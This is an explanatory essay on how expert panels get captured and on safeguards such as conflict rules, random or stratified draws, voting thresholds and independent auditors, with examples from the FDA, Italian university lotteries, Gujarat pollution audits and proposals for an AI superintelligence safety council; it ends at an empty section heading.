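# Safeguards against the capture of expert panels, from Team B to AI safety certification

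## What expert panels decide and how they are captured

An expert consensus body is a panel of specialists whose collective judgement on a technical question becomes the basis for a decision. Governments rely on such panels because ministers, legislators and judges cannot work out for themselves whether a drug damages the liver or how far the sea will rise. This gives a good deal of power to the panel and, less visibly, to whoever picks its members, words its question or funds it. A panel is captured when an interested party gains lasting control over its conclusions. The public may then go on trusting a verdict that one side has in effect written. Governments and scientists have tried safeguards such as conflict-of-interest rules, balanced membership and studies that opponents design together.

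The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, asks advisory committees for independent advice on the products it evaluates. The committees typically include scientists, a consumer representative, an industry representative and, for some topics, a patient. The FDA can overrule the committees. A separate US committee on immunisation recommends who should receive which vaccine and at what age. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hundreds of scientists review the published research over several years, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line.

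### What counts as capture

The modern idea of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. He thought an industry usually wants the state to protect it from newcomers, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that then share it, while a licence that nobody else can get keeps them out. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since 1938. He also found that state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed with trains most directly. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The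 Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have associated the two ever since.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it, and later scholars attacked that step. Almost any regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a higher bar. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Someone who alleges it should do three things:

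- state what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest;
- show that the special interest acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Motive alone does not meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because with age it would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, though writers have cited it for decades as proof of capture.

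They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a completely new regime, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. This distinction also applies to panels. A drug committee that leans somewhat towards manufacturers may still catch most dangerous drugs, in which case it makes sense to repair it.

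The three requirements distinguish the capture of a panel from honest error and from a majority view that someone happens to dislike. Experts who read thin evidence and reach the wrong answer have made a mistake, which is capture only if somebody worked to bring it about. If most qualified people hold a view, most fairly chosen panels will hold it too, and the losing side disagrees with the field, not just the panel. Anyone who alleges capture has to point to something that someone did, such as filling the seats, withholding studies or rewording the question.

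The definition is too narrow for expert panels in one respect. Carpenter and Moss do not count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture unless firms deliberately engineered it for private gain at the public's expense. But a school of thought that controls appointments can keep its rivals off a panel for decades, with much the same effect on the panel's conclusions, even if everyone involved is sincere and nobody profits. Capture of an expert body therefore includes control by a government, a campaign or a school of thought, as well as by an industry. A finding of capture still requires evidence of action.

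### Seven points of entry

Someone who wants a particular answer from a panel can try to influence seven things: the pool of qualified people, the selection of members, the charge, the evidence, the voting rule, the payment and the publication of the result.

Influence on the pool is the hardest to see, because it happens years before anyone appoints a panel. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism called industrial selection. A company funds the scientists whose methods and views already suit it, and leaves them to do their work. The money leads to papers and then promotions, so in time these scientists become the eminent ones, without anyone having to lie. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) similarly warns that anyone who wants to limit industry influence should watch for these subtle methods. Even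 a scrupulously fair appointing authority (the person or office that chooses the members) will pass on the pool's bias to the panel.

The selection of panel members has plenty of loopholes. In a letter to the US Office of Government Ethics, the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2003), together with scientists and other advocates, listed those in the rules of the time. A scientist employed by a lead-paint maker could sit on a committee about childhood lead poisoning without a legal conflict of interest, as long as the employer's competitors also had a stake in the outcome. Members whom an agency classed as "representatives" of an organisation did not have to report their finances, and the Interior Department classed all its committee members this way. One of them, on a committee about invasive species, represented the Nature Conservancy. The department treated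 him as representing only conservation, although the pesticide maker Novartis Crop Protection partly funded the Conservancy's weed-control programme. Federal law required committees to be balanced but gave no criteria for balance.

The charge is the written question and instructions that a panel receives. A committee reading the same trials may vote yes if asked whether a drug shrinks tumours but no if asked whether it helps patients live longer. The wording also settles who bears the burden of proof. When little evidence exists, a panel can honestly answer no to both "Is there evidence of harm?" and "Is there evidence of safety?"

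Companies can also influence the evidence a panel sees. They often know most about the harms of their own products, and they can withhold unwelcome studies while publishing favorable ones. Choices of method can also skew the published evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical thresholds in several studies of Meta's platforms. When Meta's researchers measured gains in well-being, they accepted p-values below 0.1, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. Collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election corrected more strictly for the number of outcomes they tested. One of those studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the result was reported as not significant, though it would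 have met the threshold used for well-being.

A panel's voting rule determines how many members an interested party must win over. If a panel of twelve needs eight votes to approve something, a party that wants a refusal needs only five members. Those five are a blocking minority, the smallest group able to prevent a decision. If approval must be unanimous, the party needs only one member.

Panel members can be paid directly, through fees and shares, or indirectly. CSPI noted that the standard federal disclosure form had no specific question about research grants or about company money given to a nominee's university centre. In certification and accounting, the financial tie can be even closer, because the organisation being examined often chooses and pays its own examiner, an arrangement called auditee-pays.

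Finally, someone has to report the panel's conclusions to the public. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said in 2023 that advisory committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes" and that approval was a matter for full-time civil servants. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on medicines, replied that without a vote the agency or the manufacturer could more easily spin the discussion. In 2025 the newsletter complained that the FDA had begun to play down the meetings as well as the votes. Califf had a point that the decision belongs with civil servants, but a recorded vote leaves the agency's authority intact and lets outsiders see when officials have departed from the advice.

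### Who captures, and in which direction

Most writing on capture is about capture by industry. An appointing authority can capture a panel more easily, because it already chooses the members and usually decides what the panel is asked. A school of thought tends to need an appointing authority's help, as in the Team B exercise of 1976, when outside critics of American intelligence estimates were allowed to write a rival assessment of the Soviet Union.

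A captured panel may reject safe products as well as approve dangerous ones. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules at an industry's behest corrosive capture, and think it has been the more plausible worry of recent decades. But the airlines and railroads Stigler described wanted regulators to block their competitors. An established drug maker may gain as much when a panel wrongly rejects a rival's product as when it wrongly approves the company's own, and a campaign against a technology has reasons to want a refusal whatever the evidence shows. Safeguards therefore need to prevent wrongful refusals as well as leniency.

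### Five remedies

Conflict-of-interest exclusion keeps people with a stake in the outcome off a panel or out of a particular vote. A second remedy changes how the appointing authority fills the seats. The authority can appoint a balanced panel, with seats for all the main competing views or interests, or use a random draw to select members from a defined pool.

The other three remedies deal with the work more than the people. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree run a joint study and agree beforehand what result would count for or against each side. In red-team review, which intelligence agencies call competitive analysis, a separate group has the job of finding flaws in a panel's conclusion. A registered evidence standard is a public, dated statement of what evidence will count and what result will decide the question, made before the results are known.

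| Remedy | Entry points it guards | Entry points it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest exclusion | Payment to members; selection of people with a known stake | Pool, charge, evidence, voting rule, publication; selection by opinion |
| Balanced or randomly drawn panel | Selection; under balance also the voting rule, if each side has a blocking minority | Pool, charge, evidence, payment, publication; under a random draw also the voting rule |
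| Adversarial collaboration | Charge and evidence; publication, if the parties report together | Pool, choice of the parties, payment, any later vote |
| Red-team review | Evidence; publication, if the critique appears with the conclusion | Pool, choice of the critics, charge, voting rule, payment |
| Registered evidence standard | Charge, evidence, publication | Pool, selection, voting rule, payment |

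None of the remedies protects the pool, and exclusion can make matters worse by shrinking it. Each remedy also requires someone to make a new decision: which views are the main ones, whose names go into the lottery, who plays the critic, or who writes the standard. Registration is also weaker when one party holds the data because, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, a company can test study designs in private and then publicly declare the one it already expects to come out well.

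### Scientific consensus as a condition for superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*). The term means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signers want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% of Americans in a national poll wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific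 agreement that it is safe and controllable.

The Statement does not say who would declare that the consensus exists. It specifies no panel, charge or threshold, so capture could occur at any of the seven points of entry.

Some early criticism concerned this clause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports an exchange in which the policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about an unconditional call never to build such systems. Ball objected to waiting until they were "proven safe" because he could not see how research would continue in practice. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz added that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark's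 comparison is less useful for ending a prohibition than for starting one, because someone must announce that the condition for ending it has been met, and campaigners against child labour never had to set such a condition.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the Statement as its starting point and sketches a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how the limits in such a treaty could later be lifted. One option is a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any relaxation by the member states. The difficulty is deciding what to ask the council. The states could ask for an overall forecast, such as the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. But governments may weigh the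 risks differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and they would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. Alternatively, the states could give the council a list of specific technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and have it judge whether anyone had solved them. That judgment would be easier to check, though Finke does not think solving any one of the candidate problems would be enough.

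Finke also expects that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, and that other parties might spend resources to keep the limits in place after safe development had become possible. He recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions within five years, and that the states would have to agree to them.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Companies would then need the department's approval before deployment. The bill also provides for an advisory board of AI experts to give the department independent scientific advice, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence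 Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit their plans before development begins. The board's advice could therefore matter both before development and before deployment.

A board of this kind would work in conditions that favor capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that AI has three features that make an industry prone to it: rapid innovation, a large gap between what firms and regulators know, and concentrated resources. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes a similar problem in research, where scientists depend on the platforms they study for data, for experiments and even for basic facts about how the products work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues extend the concern to AI, where the companies that would be regulated control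 much of the evidence and have long been a major source of the field's funding.

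## What probability theory says about random draws, balance and voting rules

Simple arithmetic can show how far random selection or a voting rule protects a panel. Random selection works well while captured experts are a minority of their field, but stops working once they are the majority. A strict voting rule makes false approvals rare, but it lets a few members block almost anything.

### A panel of eleven drawn by lot

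Suppose an appointing authority fills an eleven-seat panel by lot from a large pool of qualified people. A share p of the pool is captured, meaning these people would vote as some interested party wishes whatever the evidence shows. The number of captured members on the panel follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in eleven tosses of a biased coin. The chance of exactly j captured members is C(11, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(11 − j), where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of eleven. Summing this from j = 6 to j = 11 gives the chance of a captured majority.

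If a fifth of the pool is captured, that chance is about 1.2%. It rises to 50% when half is captured and to 75% at three-fifths. The draw therefore exaggerates any leaning in the pool, and a bigger panel exaggerates it more. With 21 seats, the chance of a captured majority is 0.1% when a fifth of the pool is captured and 83% when three-fifths is.

An appointing authority that chooses the members itself needs only six willing people to control the panel, however large the pool. If a field has 30 specialists and six are captured, a partisan official can seat all six, while a random draw would do so less than once in a thousand times. Since all the members of both panels are qualified, someone who checked only their credentials would find nothing wrong with either panel.

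This protection depends on drawing the panel only once, in public. If 20% of the pool is captured, an official who could quietly discard unwelcome results would need about 60 draws for an even chance of a captured majority. If 40% is captured, three draws would be enough.

### Majorities and blocking minorities

Suppose certification takes nine of the eleven votes instead of a simple majority of six. A blocking minority is then three members.

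| Share of the pool captured | Chance of six or more captured members (a majority) | Chance of nine or more (enough to certify alone under a nine-vote rule) | Chance of three or more (enough to block under a nine-vote rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 20% | 1.2% | under 0.01% | 38% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 0.06% | 69% |
| 40% | 25% | 0.6% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.3% | 97% |
| 60% | 75% | 12% | 99% |

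Under the nine-vote rule, captured experts can certify a product alone only about 12% of the time, even when they make up 60% of the pool. But when they make up only 20% of the pool, they still get the three votes needed to block certification 38% of the time. Requiring broad consensus therefore guards against false approval but exposes the panel to obstruction. It suits a field where the main danger is a manufacturer pushing its own product through, but works much less well where competitors or campaigners want to keep products out.

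A strict rule also blocks good products even when no member is captured. Suppose all eleven members are honest and each judges correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. A simple majority would approve a safe product 92% of the time and a harmful one about 8% of the time. Under the nine-vote rule, the panel would approve only 0.06% of harmful products, but also only 31% of safe ones.

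The economists Sah and Stiglitz formalised this trade-off, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) builds on their work. The best threshold depends on how common harmful products are and how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. For the honest panel just described, with safe and harmful products equally common, nine votes is the best threshold if a false approval is about 70 to 380 times as bad as a false refusal. Few people would put the ratio that high for a new headache pill, but those who want superintelligence to wait for broad scientific consensus presumably would, because they fear an irreversible mistake.

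Li and Hai also tested the idea on 28 language models acting as judges, which cast 174,384 votes on tasks such as deciding whether a computer program was correct. They set thresholds using half the questions and measured the losses on the other half. Thresholds fitted to the loss from each kind of error and to the models' pattern of errors reduced the average loss by about 16% compared with simple majority voting. Roughly four-fifths of that reduction came from fitting the threshold to those losses and to each model's own error rates, and the rest came from using data on which models tended to err together.

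### Accuracy and the price of exclusion

The same calculation that gives the probability of a captured majority can also give the probability that a majority is right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and members make their errors independently, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching certainty.

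If eleven panel members are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 75%, and the panel would need nearly fifty members to get back to 92%. Excluding people with conflicts of interest reduces accuracy in this way when those with ties to an industry are also the best informed about it, as they may well be where specialists without ties are scarce.

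Exclusion can be worth the loss of accuracy, depending on how many captured members it keeps out. Suppose the panel of eleven keeps its experts, and one member would approve anything while the other ten are each right 70% of the time. The panel still rejects a harmful product 85% of the time, compared with 75% if exclusion cut everyone's accuracy to 60%. With two such members, it rejects harmful products 73% of the time, slightly less often than the panel with exclusion, though it approves 97% of safe ones. On these figures, exclusion is worthwhile only if it removes at least two people who would push the same way and false approvals matter much more than false refusals.

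Actual exclusion rules may reduce accuracy much less than this. Some evidence comes from Italy, where a lottery fills the committees that decide who may become a professor, so economists can compare committees that differ only by luck. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, found that better-published members made better choices. When a member whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger replaced an average one, newly qualified associate professors were about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, from a base of 17%. The candidates these committees rejected did no better than other rejected candidates, so the committees were choosing better as well as being stricter. The effect of one seat is small, and judging a career is different from judging whether a product is safe, but a rule that removed most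 of a field's leading people would affect every seat.

### Correlated errors

If members do err independently, the margin of a vote is a good guide to how far to trust it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is now each member's accuracy, q is 1 − p and d is the margin in votes. If each member is right 70% of the time, a 6–5 majority is also right 70% of the time, so it is no more reliable than a single member. A 9–2 majority is right 99.7% of the time. If an agency announces only that its panel "recommended approval", the public can't tell which kind of majority it was.

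But experts seldom err independently. They read the same papers and learned the same methods, often from the same teachers. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes but doesn't remove these shared influences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. According to the entry, members' errors become independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, including any misleading evidence. But when the shared evidence is misleading, most members are likely to be wrong, which violates the other assumption of Condorcet's theorem.

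Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels all judge the same body of evidence. Adding members to such a panel helps it interpret the evidence but cannot correct for studies that a company has withheld. A party that controls the evidence can therefore mislead a panel of any size, even one chosen by a fair lottery.

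*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces a panel's effective size. If γ is the correlation between any two members' votes, then n members are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, as measured by how much the share of votes varies. Eleven members are equivalent to five and a half independent members at a correlation of 0.1, and to fewer than three at 0.3. How often a large majority is wrong depends on how often a shared influence pushes members below even odds of being right, not on correlation alone. If a standard laboratory test misses one hazard in ten, and nearly everyone trusts the test, even an enormous panel will get those cases wrong.

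Li and Hai calculate this floor for a model in which one common factor affects every judgement. If each member is right with probability p and the underlying judgements have correlation ρ, the majority of an unlimited panel is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. They measured an average ρ of about 0.6 between openly available language models from different families. At that level, an infinitely large panel whose members are each right 70% of the time would be right only about 75% of the time. They also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, so requiring unanimity may give less reassurance than it appears to.

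Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) recover part of Condorcet's conclusion. They prove, under more defensible assumptions, that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. For a panel of experts, however, finding members who would make different mistakes is often more useful than adding members. *More, better or different?* (2024) notes that when members have strong biases, a committee's composition can strongly affect its chance of being right. A simple random draw leaves that composition to chance and the make-up of the pool.

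### Stratified draws

A stratified draw combines balance with chance. The appointing authority divides the pool into groups, called strata, decides how many seats each will have, and fills those seats by lot. Suppose a fifth of the pool works for industry and these are the only captured people in it. If industry is limited to two of eleven seats, captured members cannot form a majority or a blocking minority of three. The limit doesn't cover people with unrecorded ties, because they are placed in another stratum.

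Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on policy, already use draws of this kind. They invite a large random sample of people, collect the volunteers, and then draw the panel under quotas for features such as age and sex. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a method that, when quotas are the only constraint, gives every panel that meets them the same chance of selection. Other methods try to give every volunteer an equal chance, but *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that exact equality is impossible when the quotas have to correct a skewed pool. Volunteers from an underrepresented group are then more likely to get a seat, which gives others a reason to claim to belong to it. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) studies how to limit the gain from such false claims. On an expert panel, a scientist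 with consulting income might be tempted to register as independent.

Whoever defines the strata regains much of the power that random selection was supposed to remove. Suppose 90% of specialists hold one view and 10% hold another, and an eleven-member panel needs nine votes for a decision, so any three members can block it. A plain draw gives the smaller group about one seat, and three or more only 9% of the time. If the appointing authority instead treats the two views as equal schools and allots six seats to one and five to the other, the smaller group gains a veto without persuading anyone. The opposite abuse is to define strata by discipline alone, so that every seat for toxicologists, for example, can go to the same school of toxicology.

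Quotas also protect only the categories that someone thought to include. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that proportional numbers of women and of young people do not guarantee proportional numbers of young women. Similarly, a panel with seats for academics and for engineers may have no academic engineers. A sensible appointing authority would publish the strata and the reasons for them before anyone knew who had volunteered, and let outsiders object.

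### The case for choosing by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has made the best-known recent argument that selecting members by lot resists capture, though he applies it to legislatures. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), he calls an elected official captured if the official uses the position to advance the interests of the powerful at the expense of responsive or good policy. Voters could in principle remove such officials, but most do not know what their representative has done, understand little about the issue, and cannot tell whether a decision was good for them or the country. Guerrero argues that without informed voters, elections fail to hold officials to account, and powerful interests gain influence over them instead.

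His alternative is to draw lawmakers by lot. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026) describes the full scheme as 20 legislatures, each with 450 randomly selected citizens and responsible for one subject, such as health care or trade. If 40% of the public were captured, the chance of a captured majority would be less than one in 100,000 among 450 members, compared with 25% on a panel of eleven. Groups that large offer strong protection, but few technical fields could fill 450 seats.

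Guerrero's point about ignorant voters applies only loosely to expert panels, because nobody elects them. A simpler argument, which *Maximally Random Sortition* attributes to the philosophers Dowlen and Stone, applies better. They value lotteries because a lottery decides between equally acceptable options without letting illicit reasons influence the choice. If a panel is drawn fairly, its members can't have bought their seats or owe them to a patron. The argument is weaker for experts, who may not be equally acceptable because they differ in how much they know. The appointing authority can raise the standard for entering the pool, but the stricter the standard, the smaller the pool and the more influence goes to whoever sets it. Drawing ordinary citizens instead avoids a shortage of people, but they need experts to brief them, and someone has to choose those experts.

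An interested party can also wait until the draw is over before trying to influence the members. *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024), on the blog Equality by Lot, lists bribes, insider trading tips and comfortable jobs for members or their relatives. It suggests a secret ballot as a partial defence, since a briber could not check how a member voted, though lobbyists could still reward members for what they said in open debate. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* adds that Guerrero's safeguards against such rewards might work just as well for elected politicians. The danger is greater for experts than for citizens, because the industry under review may be their most likely next employer. A panel could publish the vote count and each side's reasons without names, which would let outsiders see the margin and make votes harder to buy.

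Greene objects mainly that Guerrero's scheme leaves no place for organised opposition. She cites John Stuart Mill, who thought an assembly needs a focal point from which dissenters can push back against prevailing views. A lottery may seat a good critic but cannot guarantee one. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg accepts that randomly selected citizens should not do open-ended lawmaking and would have them oversee officials to prevent capture. An expert panel with a narrow written charge is closer to that oversight role than to a legislature, so the case for choosing members by lot is stronger for such panels than for parliaments.

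### Lots in Italian universities and courts

Random draws can assign examiners as well as fill panels, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For panels of experts, the best evidence comes from Italy. Before 2008, university departments there hired professors through committees of five. The department appointed one member, and professors in the field elected the other four, often after trading favors over whose candidate would win. The 2008 reform had professors elect twelve people, from whom the education ministry drew four at random. The department still appointed the fifth member.

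*Does random selection of commissioners improve the quality of selected candidates?* (Checchi, De Poli and Rettore, 2017) compared 664 competitions at four universities before and after the reform. For associate professorships in fields that rely on citation counts, having a committee member from one's own university raised a candidate's chance of success by 19 percentage points before the reform and 4 points after it. In other fields, the advantage fell from 29 points to 19. Part of the decline would have happened anyway, because the number of applicants per competition roughly doubled and everyone's chances fell.

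Candidates who already worked in the hiring department lost much less from the reform. They won about half the qualifications both before and after it, perhaps because their department still appointed a member of every committee. The random draw weakened one kind of favoritism, but committees did not clearly give more weight to scientific quality.

Since 2012 Italy has used a national system with a tighter draw. The ministry sets minimum publication records, eligible professors volunteer, and a public computerised lottery fills five seats. The draw is stratified: no two members may come from the same university, and large subfields must have a seat. A candidate needs four of the five votes for approval. Makany and Zinovyeva report an average pool of 26 people. If five of the 26 belonged to one faction, it would have the four seats needed to approve a candidate by itself in about 0.2% of draws.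 It would have the two seats needed to block a candidate in about 24%.

Selecting panel members at random does not make them impartial. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2015), in *Connections in Scientific Committees*, used 300,000 individual evaluations from the Italian system and found that applicants tended to get more favorable reports from randomly selected evaluators they were connected to. Some of this difference may reflect real knowledge, since a colleague knows things that a file does not show. A rule that members abstain on people they have worked with would remove both the bias and this information.

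The national system is also shrinking its own pool of volunteers. Committee members serve two years, essentially unpaid, and review hundreds of candidates. Makany and Zinovyeva estimate that serving reduces a researcher's output by about a fifth of a typical year's publications in total, and that it discourages the most productive people most from volunteering again. About half of eligible professors volunteered in 2012, but about 35% did in 2021. Drawing members at random from volunteers protects a panel only while good people keep volunteering, so an appointing authority that relies on this method should pay members or relieve them of other work.

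In March 2026 Italian voters rejected, by 53% to 47%, a constitutional reform that would have used lots to choose the councils governing the careers of judges and prosecutors. Carucci (2026), in *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity?*, explains that supporters wanted to free the existing council from factions of magistrates after a 2019 scandal exposed the factions' hidden dealings with politicians. Opponents replied that members chosen by lot would no longer answer to the judges they governed. Judges and prosecutors would have been drawn from their whole profession, but the other third of the members, law professors and lawyers, would have been drawn from a list compiled by Parliament. Lattanzi and Martinico, in Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026), note that the text neither set the length of that list nor included any guarantee for parliamentary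 minorities. A majority could therefore have listed only its allies, so that anyone drawn from the list would have been one of them.

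## Experiments on auditors, disclosure and appointed critics

Italy's lotteries changed who judged the candidates, but nobody could check the committees' verdicts against a known right answer. Pollution readings are easier to check, because a second laboratory can measure emissions from the same chimney. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat used such repeat measurements to test what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Laboratory experiments have also tested whether it helps to tell people about an adviser's conflict of interest, or to appoint someone to argue against the group.

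### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

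Factories still paid for their own audits. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A factory could also shop around for a favorable report, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win work.

The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment, beginning in 2009, on 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile mills. They picked about half at random for a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

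- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

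The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found 59% of factories over it. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Such a reading cost nothing to invent and made the factory look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied with the law.

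The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors still understated pollution. Thirty-nine percent of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks at the same group of factories.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Screening auditors for good character, or for ties to a particular factory, would have missed most of the problem, because the tie arose when the factory hired the auditor.

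Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

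The factories had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. An expert panel that only advises has no comparable power, so more honest reports from it may not change what companies do.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the four changes because the factories in the new system received them all together. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each change on its own. The new fee was also nearly twice the usual price, which amounts to a fifth change.

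They also expected the parts to depend on each other. A factory that still chose its auditor could pick a lenient one, even if a central pool paid the bill. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody checked their work, a factory could bribe the one it was given. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor would have to skimp on the sampling.

Some of the evidence concerns individual parts of the new system. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. No such jump occurred under the old system. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks probably mattered too, since towards the end of the experiment, audit firms that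 had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at factories where they had not previously expected one.

The higher fee alone is a less likely explanation. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price, so a typical auditor did not profit by switching to honest work. The fee covered most of the extra cost, and the chance of a back-check made it risky to falsify readings. If each factory's readings had a one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified the readings of ten factories would have had an 89% chance of at least one check.

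Italian towns provide better evidence on the effect of assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their own budgets, until a 2011 reform required auditors to be chosen by lottery. The reform was part of a larger austerity package, but its effect can be isolated because the other measures took effect immediately, while each town switched to the lottery only when its current auditor's term ended (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. The switch broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more in tax.

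The improvement was largest in towns where the risk of capture had been highest before the reform. It was also larger where the auditor had more expertise. Vannutelli interprets this as a possible trade-off between bias and information, similar to the one exclusion rules create on expert panels.

*Auditor Hiring Control*, a 2023 experiment with highly experienced company auditors, points in the other direction. The auditors saw managers as more powerful when the managers controlled hiring, but those who saw managers as powerful were more willing to challenge them. Perhaps experienced professionals become more alert when they can see the pressure on them. However, the experiment measured their willingness to challenge in a single exercise, and an auditor who depends on the client year after year has more to lose.

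### What happened to the Gujarat scheme

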